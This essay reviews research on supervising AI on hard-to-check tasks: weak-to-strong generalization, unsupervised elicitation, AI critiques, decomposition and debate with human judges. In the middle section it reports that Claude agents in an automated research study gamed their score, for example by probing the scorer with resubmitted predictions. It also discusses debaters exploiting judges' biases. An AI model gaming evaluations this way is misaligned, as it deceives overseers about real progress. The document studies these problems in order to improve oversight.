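For other tasks, a rubric only measures how thorough the work looks. Suppose a report has to estimate the probability that a method which stopped a small model from lying would keep a much larger one honest. A rubric could require the report to describe the experiments, discuss rival explanations, admit that the larger model might be hiding its lies, and give a probability. A report could meet every requirement and still be badly wrong about the probability. The rubric has no criterion for the right probability because its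 writers don't know what it is. After training on such a rubric, the model would write more careful-looking reports and score higher, whether or not its estimates had improved.

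## Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

When nobody can write a rubric that rewards the right answer, developers can leave the task out and train the model on problems whose answers people can check, such as mathematics and programming. They hope the skill will carry over to the task they left out. Medical students similarly practise on old cases with a known diagnosis before they see undiagnosed patients.

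### The argument over transfer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects training on checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares current reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text, much of it fan fiction, and didn't generalize well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern with a crude estimate. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks, and he expects more transfer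 as the range widens.

Patel objected that Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested some doubt about whether models generalise. Amodei replied that there is already "substantial generalization" from tasks people can verify to tasks they can't. He was 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Most of his remaining uncertainty about the technology concerned work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he was wrong, he expected that models would still be able to do all verifiable tasks and many of the others.

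The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker support than it seems, because it shows only that broad training carries over from some checkable tasks to others. Researchers could measure how well a model predicted kinds of writing it hadn't learned from by checking its predictions against the actual next word, and house prices are checkable too. Amodei gave no figures in the interview for transfer to uncheckable tasks. His doubtful cases also differ from the tasks that worry the AISI researchers, because people can eventually find out, at some expense, whether a gene-editing method works in the laboratory or a spacecraft reaches Mars.

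The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei but expects models to do somewhat worse on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. It adds that more work is verifiable than people assume, if you count the checkable parts of larger tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Wiblin (2026), he says he finds the leading models useful but expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, plus others that a non-specialist can't detect. He thinks developers have optimised the models to give answers that users will find convincing. The models have become better at avoiding detectable mistakes, so their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate.

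Ord also sees a gap within mathematics, where checking is easiest. He was impressed when an AI system disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that mathematicians hadn't known were related. But he thought it unclear whether such systems could work out which questions are worth asking, and he said they couldn't create new theories the way Claude Shannon created information theory. If he is right, great skill at the crisp task of proving statements has so far brought only modest skill at the fuzzy task of choosing which ones to prove. His evidence is mostly his own experience with the models, though, and he didn't measure either skill.

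Bowkis and colleagues cite Amodei's interview when they argue that models write well because people can judge writing and give reliable feedback on it. Their argument removes one piece of evidence for transfer, but it isn't evidence against transfer. A better test would be to train a model much more on mathematics and code, with no feedback on its prose, and see whether readers preferred its essays afterwards. Even a clear success would only show transfer to a fuzzy task that people can already judge.

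### Practising on a substitute

Developers can look beyond mathematics and code for a checkable task that closely resembles the one they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call the task the model should eventually perform the "true task" and the easier one used for practice the "training proxy". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI system is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A developer could describe a test and the system that took it, ask the model how often that system lied, and reward predictions close to the recorded figure.

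This might work because both tasks require some understanding of what makes AI systems lie. Models can also learn to predict research results. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 published comparisons was better than a panel of experts at telling which of two methods had worked.

But the recorded results miss whatever the tests that produced them missed. Suppose researchers tested 100 systems, of which ten lie, and the tests caught six. A model that predicts all 100 results perfectly will predict a clean result for the four systems that hid their lies. It gets a perfect score without learning what separates those four from the honest systems, though a new experiment would be most useful for catching those four. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the training proxy is no better than the honesty tests behind it. This may be slightly too strong, since a model could learn why the six systems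 lied and use that to design a test that catches the other four. But a developer who can't identify those four can't tell whether this has happened.

People's ratings of the model's experiment designs can't settle whether the training carried over, because higher ratings after training could mean that the designs are better or only that they look more impressive. Somebody would have to judge the designs correctly to tell which, and developers trained the model on a proxy task because they couldn't rely on anybody to do that.

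The problem is only partly circular, because checking a proxy takes far fewer judgements than training a model. If a team of experts needed a month to establish the true quality of a design, they could never supply the thousands of judgements that training needs. But they could assess twenty designs from before training and twenty from after, which might be enough to reveal a large improvement. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about methods that help people judge better. Training on a proxy and using such a method to verify the transfer may be more efficient than using the method throughout training. Either way, people must be able to judge the task reliably, even if slowly.

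They also suggest testing proxies on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, and using older models so that there are more problems to choose from. If practice at predicting honesty tests made a model better at these problems, that would be a reason to trust the proxy. Trusting it would still mean assuming that the unsolved problems resemble the solved ones, but problems that people have solved and confirmed are probably easier to judge than the rest.

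The alternative is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what a model will learn from a given kind of training. Nobody has one yet. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about whether skills carry over from training to real use, because developers can keep training a model on the tasks it is given in use.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers can also train a model on the true task with labels from a supervisor who is often wrong, and hope that the model ends up better than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). To study what happens when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

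They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three results:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{achieved}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

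If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the same model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, then the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers. Even with a PGR of 1, the model in this example would be wrong 20% of the time.

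The method seems plausible because a large model has already learned a lot from its initial training on text. A model that can write complicated code probably contains some information about whether the code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor then only has to indicate which question the model should answer, and doesn't need to teach it anything new.

With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the large model for being confident in its own answers, which makes it easier for the model to give answers that differ from the supervisor's. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does. No method worked consistently across all the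 tasks, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

These models are long out of date, but still nobody can calculate a PGR for a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because that requires correct answers to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues also checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. To guard against fooling themselves, they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks for the end, a safeguard that developers working on a real fuzzy task wouldn't have.

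### Nine Claude agents on the problem

Anthropic has since used AI agents to look for better ways of learning from a weak supervisor, a problem with a measurable score. In an April post on X, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research isn't crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He explained that Anthropic chose this problem because progress on it would let agents work on fuzzier ones, where people can provide only weak supervision.

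In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak supervisor and a newer one with 4 billion as the student. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each proposing ideas and training models in its own isolated environment and sharing findings on a forum. Within five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, this cost about $18,000.

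The comparison with people favored the agents. The agents probably had several times as many working hours, and they could invent methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them practice on the test set. If otherwise identical training runs differ in PGR by a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will beat the average by about 0.125 through luck alone. Luck of that size would explain only a small part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

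The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could do well without using the weak supervisor at all.
- On programming questions, they grouped solutions by which model seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were usually right. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked.
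- They tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next.
- They changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer to that question. They did this for the five questions on which they were least certain.

The last trick is blatant but wouldn't have gained much. On a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 percentage points, five extra correct answers would add 0.025 to the PGR. The shortcuts in mathematics and programming were more damaging, so the team used only the chat task for the main search. When the team patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours.

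Two of the methods were then tried on new material, with permission to adjust settings but not to change the method. The best method from the chat task also worked on mathematics and programming. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it depended on the student's untrained answers, which were much worse there. The team also tried a top-performing method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could be chance. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model could do, and they haven't tried some richer ways of asking it.

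This is strong evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a research problem with a score, but weak evidence that their methods will work elsewhere. Testing on unfamiliar questions from the same subject didn't reliably expose the agents' shortcuts, because some shortcuts worked on those questions too. The researchers caught them because they could compare a high score with what the agents had done. On a fuzzy task, they would have to notice a shortcut without knowing whether the high score was deserved.

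### When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

All of these experiments used a small model in place of people, and its mistakes may be easier to overcome than theirs. Suppose a fifth of research reports contain polished mistakes, and the student model can tell those reports from the rest. Evaluators mark every report as sound or unsound, and the student learns the more common verdict for each kind, so with correct labels it would be right every time.

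| Evaluators' errors | Evaluators' accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong on a random fifth of all reports | 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Approve every polished mistake | 80% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Approve 60% of polished mistakes | 88% | 80% | −0.67 |

Random errors do no harm here because the correct verdict is always the more common one, but the student does learn consistent errors. The evaluators are right more often in the last row than in the first, but there the student does worse than they do because it learns to always approve the bad reports, which they approve 60% of the time. It does this even though it has the information it needs to identify those reports.

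The small models Burns and colleagues used made more mistakes on some examples than on others, which is harder to overcome than uniform noise. But they worried that a large model might find human errors easier to copy than a small model's, a difference they call imitation saliency. A large model that has read an enormous amount of human writing has probably learned how people think, including where they go wrong, but it may not have learned how a small model goes wrong. They also point out that their large models had seen people perform the tasks well during initial training, whereas a superhuman model wouldn't have seen examples of superhuman alignment research.

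Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the idea precise for a simple kind of student. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent, *e*<sub>in</sub>, and a part that it isn't, *e*<sub>out</sub>. If *A* is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{student}=A+\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

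The student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the others. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 can produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6. If *A* is 2, the student's error is 3 when it can represent 1 of the supervisors' 5 points of error, and 6 when it can represent 4.

A more capable student makes fewer errors of its own, so *A* is smaller, but it can also represent more of the supervisor's errors. A student that could represent anything would have an *A* of zero and inherit every one of its supervisor's errors. The formula assumes a linear learner, and large language models aren't linear. Developers can stop training early, before a model has learned the supervisor's finer mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends this after analyzing other kinds of student, and finds that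 the weak supervisor's quality is one of the main limits on the result.

Comparing several supervisors doesn't expose an error they share, and Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled examples can't reveal it. A few trusted labels can help a lot, and the number needed to choose among supervisors doesn't grow with the size of the student. This is useful for tasks where experts can establish some answers, but only at great expense.

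Starting from a capable model doesn't guarantee that the errors cancel either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a student whose initial training and supervisor are biased in different ways. Mixing the two generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data the student gets. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but describes it as impractical to implement.

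Developers might do better by training only on the labels that are likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to identify these from a model's internal activity, and notes that confidently wrong labels can ruin training when new examples differ from old ones. Some of the Claude agents' methods also selected labels, but in ways that could backfire with human supervisors. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, favoured examples whose label was easy to predict from the student's internal representation and matched the labels of similar examples. This should remove scattered mistakes, but it would tend to keep labels produced by a bias towards polished reports, because those would be predictable and consistent. Another, with a PGR of 0.68, trained first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about. That could go badly with human supervisors, because people can be confident and wrong,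 as Kahneman's army assessments show.

Much of the chat task also used human preferences as the correct answers. A student with a perfect PGR on those questions would agree with the people who labelled them, including about any polished answers those people overrated. To test the analogy properly, researchers would need a task where people make consistent mistakes and the correct answers are known independently. They could then train a large model on people's labels and see whether it learned the correct answers or the mistakes.

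### Answers without labels

If human labels would teach a model human mistakes, developers could try unsupervised elicitation, which does without those labels and relies on the idea that true answers fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a model labels a set of examples itself and then repairs contradictions, such as two incompatible answers both marked correct. The software divides the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and has it relabel the remaining group. After several rounds, the labels should be consistent and easy to predict from one another. On small training sets, the method has matched training on correct answers.

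An older method looks inside the model. Contrast-Consistent Search, introduced in 2022, takes a claim, adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and records the model's internal activity for each. It then trains a small program called a probe to turn each recording into a probability of truth, *p*⁺ for the "yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "no" version. Training minimises

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

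The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The Claude agents used this kind of probe in a method that reached a PGR of 0.93.

But a probe that detects whether a character in the prompt would agree with the claim can also give 0.9 for one version and 0.1 for the other. It will get the same excellent score as a probe that detects truth, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

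In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how often such approaches fail. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to compare methods that use no labels with methods that learn from an easy, labelled task. One of the methods that used labels trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder questions. This is a small-scale version of training on checkable tasks and hoping the skill carries over.

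In one experiment, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from a pair. Performance fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation and changes of tense lowered performance less. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, but most of the methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead. Human approval might be as prominent inside a model as political leaning, in which case a method that avoids human labels could still find what people would approve of.

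Canavan and colleagues also varied the mix of training examples, and the methods did worse when one kind of example was rare or absent. This could be a problem for a developer looking for malicious code, who will mostly have harmless code to train on. Even these results may slightly overstate how well the methods work. Some methods can separate claims into two groups without showing which group is true. For those methods, the researchers chose whichever labeling of the groups scored better, which requires an answer key.

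Their last challenge, which comes closest to a fuzzy research question, mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the opinions, but none did this reliably. Combining several methods helped only sometimes. The models date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better. Until they do, a developer who asks a model whether a fix for lying in a small model will work in a much larger one could get a confident answer that has no good basis.

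## Can people judge better with AI help?

If developers can't trust human labels and can't train reliably without them, they could try to improve the labels. A model that writes research reports can also help people check them, for instance by pointing out mistakes. But it can also mislead reviewers, and on a fuzzy task they have no answer key to tell whether they were helped or misled.

### Testing the help without an answer key

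Researchers can still test such help by choosing tasks that are hard for some people but not for others. They ask non-experts to judge work with AI assistance, then compare their verdicts with an expert's. Cotra proposed this method in 2021, and researchers call it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. If a kind of help lets a business owner judge a contract almost as well as a lawyer, it might also help lawyers with contracts that are too complex for them.

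In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam and reading questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and the pairs did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. But a pair can beat both scores without the person judging the chatbot's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 47.5%, while a chatbot gets 60% right. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the chatbot on the others, she can expect 72%. With a chatbot that gets 95% right, the same strategy gives 96.5%, so she adds 1.5 points to the chatbot's score instead of 12.

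Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly than those who had one or none. A fair test therefore has to use questions the non-experts know very little about, and compare their accuracy with the model's.

Sandwiching can't reveal mistakes that experts share, because it uses the experts' verdicts as the standard. It may also overstate how well AI help would work on the hardest questions. A model that explains contract law to a business owner was trained on a great deal of writing by lawyers, but there is no such writing on a question that nobody has answered.

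Bowkis and colleagues also recommend using finished research as a test, since it provides a standard that doesn't depend on expert opinion. Researchers show judges the early evidence on a question that later work settled, and see whether AI help brings them closer to the eventual answer. This could catch a mistake that a whole field was making at the time. But it covers only questions that have been settled, and some published answers are wrong. The judges may also have heard the result, even if it was published too late to be in the model's training data.

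### Three ways to help with one flawed claim

Suppose a report claims that a new training method will stop a very large language model from lying. In three smaller models of increasing size, the method cut the rate of lying from 40% to 2%. An appendix mentions that the team built its training and test questions from the same twenty templates. The models may have learned to be honest only when they recognise a template, and a busy reviewer could easily miss this.

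An AI critic could read the report and list its problems. It might point out the shared templates, but it might also point out an unlabelled chart and wrongly claim that the sample was too small. The reviewer still has to decide which criticisms are true, how much each one matters, and whether the critic missed something worse.

An AI system could instead use decomposition, which means breaking the claim into smaller questions. Did the rate of lying fall? Did the test questions differ from the training questions? Did the effect weaken in larger models? Would it persist in a model far larger than any tested? A reviewer with the data could answer the first three in an afternoon. The last is nearly as hard as judging the original claim, and she also has to decide whether the list is complete and what the answers imply together.

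In a debate, one model argues that the claim is sound and another argues that it isn't. The critic brings up the templates. Its opponent replies that the small models also answered 200 freely worded questions honestly, and the critic answers that those questions closely paraphrase the templates. If the debaters agree that everything depends on this point, the reviewer only has to decide whether the 200 questions are close paraphrases, not assess the whole report.

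In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. A debater earns a reward for convincing the judge, which encourages it to expose its opponent's mistakes. The method works if it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one, and if the judge can recognise a good refutation.

### Critiques find more flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early OpenAI experiment in which people looked for flaws in short summaries, such as a summary of a story's setting. The criteria for a good summary are fairly fuzzy, but some of the summaries had been deliberately written with a flaw that was hard to spot. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help, and 45% of the time when they could also read up to eight AI-written critiques. The help didn't make them much less careful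 about which criticisms they accepted, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid, compared with 73% without help.

That is a large improvement, though people with help still missed more than half the planted flaws. With critiques, the average rating of model-written summaries also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knew what the ratings should have been, so the fall shows that critiques make people harsher, but not whether they make people more accurate. Saunders and colleagues also found that the models seemed able to recognise some bad answers without being able to explain what was wrong, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

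In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied computer code, where a bug is usually a matter of fact. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written code, then trained a version of GPT-4 to find them. The model caught substantially more of these bugs than other programmers, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Programmers who could see the model's comments also wrote more complete reviews than those working alone.

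The critic often reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers working with it removed many of these false reports, so together they made fewer than the critic alone, but still more than programmers without help. Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones.

False criticisms can cancel out much of the benefit. Suppose 20 reports in every 100 have a serious flaw, and a critic objects to 80% of the flawed reports and 20% of the sound ones. It will object to 16 flawed reports and 16 sound ones. A reviewer who rejects every report the critic objects to will wrongly reject the 16 sound ones and wrongly approve the 4 flawed ones it missed. That is 20 mistakes, as many as she would make by approving everything. The objections show her which reports to check, but she gains accuracy only if she can tell a real problem from a false one.

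McAleese and colleagues also tried their critic on ordinary chatbot answers that one person had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. A second person who saw the critic's objections agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers to which the critic had objected. A persuasive false objection would also count as a success. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this sort of risk, warning that critics may introduce new consistent biases while removing old ones, and that the new biases could make training worse.

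### Smaller questions help when people can answer them

People checking court papers have benefited from a form of decomposition. When someone sued over a debt never responds, the court can issue a default judgment against them, but only if the creditor's papers meet certain requirements, including the date of the last payment, the balance owed and the debtor's address. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 204 people took part in a test of an AI assistant that helps check such requirements one at a time. The assistant maintained or improved precision (the share of reported items that were right) on all seven requirements, and recall (the share of relevant items that people found) on six.

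This is close to the best case for decomposition, because the law supplies the list of questions and the papers contain most of the answers. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues used harder questions. They paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had established the correct answers. All the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were usually but not always right, and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

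People with the list of smaller questions were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so the list made no detectable difference. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Experts thought that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one question on the list would probably have pointed people towards the right answer, but often fewer than half of the questions did. With or without the list, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

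The freelancers may have mostly looked for support for an answer they already expected to be right. If so, a reviewer who sees the smaller questions before the model's verdict might do better, but this study didn't test that. Bowkis and colleagues argue that breaking a task into parts helps as long as people can judge the parts more easily than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

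An argument can also be wrong even though each of its steps looks sound. Suppose it has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the whole argument is sound only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), but a reviewer who checks any single step will probably find nothing wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a version of this problem in debate, where the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can't refute the argument because it can't identify which step fails.

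### Debate before human judges

The early debate experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues compared human debates with advice from one person, whom they told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing the adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes with an adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

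These results are encouraging, but the questions had known answers and the debaters could often settle a dispute by quoting the story. Much of the benefit came from giving judges evidence they lacked. Reviewers of research often already have all the evidence but don't know what it implies.

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more capable single advisers made them less accurate. A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let *t* be how strongly the evidence itself pulls a judge towards the truth, and let *h* and *d* be the persuasive skill of the honest and the dishonest side. The probability of a right verdict might then be

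$$P(\text{right verdict})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t+h-d)}}$$

If *t* is 1 and both debaters have a skill of 3, their skill cancels out and the judge is right 73% of the time. With a single adviser of skill 3 and no opponent, the judge is right 98% of the time when the adviser defends the truth but 12% when it defends a falsehood, for an average of 55%. Debate keeps its advantage only if both sides are about equally skilled and the truth is easier to defend. If lying well gave the dishonest side one extra point of skill, the judge would be right only 50% of the time.

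Later experiments gave judges less to rely on. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to a chatbot and 71% afterwards, but the chatbot's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the rest), though it seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong.

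Each person saw one question that the chatbot had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 people still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, people noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. People can sometimes find an AI system's mistakes in a subject they don't know, but this will become harder if better models contradict themselves less often.

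*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of experiments with human judges, with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions with known answers about little-known science and technology, such as whether mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) raises safety concerns. The judges chose between two statements, then chose again after either reading a debate or questioning a single AI adviser. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

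| What happened | Right before | Right after |
|---|---:|---:|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of judges, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups of judges, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first row and in the two voting rows are statistically significant, but the first is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy in that group would have risen from 41% to 50% if everyone had tossed a coin after reading the debate. The percentages match 53 right answers from 92 people, only seven more than coin tosses would produce on average. The people with a single adviser started near 50%, so tossing a coin would have barely changed their accuracy.

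Debate therefore seems to make people less sure of mistaken beliefs, but the evidence that it leads them to the truth is weaker. Results were more mixed when weaker AI models judged the debates, although *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate helped in training with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

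### Can a debater exploit the judge?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks affect people's verdicts. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case that favoured that side. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2), and they worked for the false accusation as well as the true one. The experiment was too small to show which tricks were responsible.

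Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so jargon may have less effect on average than they found. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out that the jargon meant nothing or that the argument was circular, as a debater is supposed to. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to tricks that go unanswered. Measuring how well debate protects them would require repeating the experiment with opponents who can respond.

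In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and AISI (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are without an opponent. They ran 18,978 text conversations between 6,923 people and either AI or human persuaders. On questions of British policy, 56 elite competitive debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

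The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the experimenters limited an AI system to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

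This is a strong reason not to rely on a single AI adviser, which could persuade a reviewer with a stream of claims she can't check. It doesn't show that debate fails, because nobody argued the other side in these conversations, policy opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, and listeners weren't trying to work out which of two answers was true. In a debate, both sides can be equally skilled at persuasion, and an opponent can challenge the false claims that listeners miss.

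The study suggests limiting how much debaters can say. Carro and colleagues held their debaters to 100 words per turn, partly to keep the judges' attention. But a limit could hurt the honest side if explaining a mistake takes much more space than making it. Judges would also need more than a general warning about persuasive language, since the listeners credited AI systems with strong arguments and with teaching them a lot.

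### Results on fuzzy tasks are scarce

Among these studies with human judges, the experiment by Saunders and colleagues used the fuzziest material, summaries, but its clearest result is about planted flaws. The other studies mostly used questions with a single right answer, because researchers needed one to calculate accuracy.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says his team at Anthropic doesn't really know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model or a person think a problem through wouldn't improve results on them. This could be true of choosing the more appealing of two short poems, where a reader's first impression may be as good as a considered one.

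But wrong labels could also explain the results. If the people who supplied the labels judged quickly and made a shared mistake, someone who reasoned carefully to the right answer would be marked wrong. The results would then look the same even if reasoning had helped. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would need some fuzzy tasks with much more reliable labels, such as questions that later research has settled.

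Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment closer to the work they worry about. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it could count how many the reviewers miss with each method. The hidden errors might not resemble those a model makes unintentionally, but the reviewers would at least be judging research rather than trivia.

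### Help that doesn't need AI

Developers can also choose their judges more carefully, though general tests of reasoning don't seem to be much use for this. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who scored higher on a numeracy test were slightly more accurate, but the correlation was 0.25, so numeracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation. A test of resisting tempting wrong answers, with questions like the bat-and-ball problem, had no detectable relation to accuracy. Telling people they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies didn't help either.

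Judges' confidence was more useful in the debate experiments. Carro and colleagues found that people who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, were right about 61% of the time. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But they made up only 28% of the total, so developers who kept just those verdicts would pay for almost four judgments for each one they kept.

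Combining judges' answers improved accuracy less than the table suggests. After the debate, the judges whose votes were combined averaged about 61% individually, compared with 62.5% for a simple majority. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy equally before and after the debate, so it didn't increase the gain from the debate. In a separate part of the experiment, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

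A longer or better-organised discussion might do more. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question, read a summary of everyone's reasons with no names attached, and revise their answers, repeating this over a few rounds. A junior researcher can therefore disagree with a famous one without embarrassment, and nobody has to defend an earlier answer in public.

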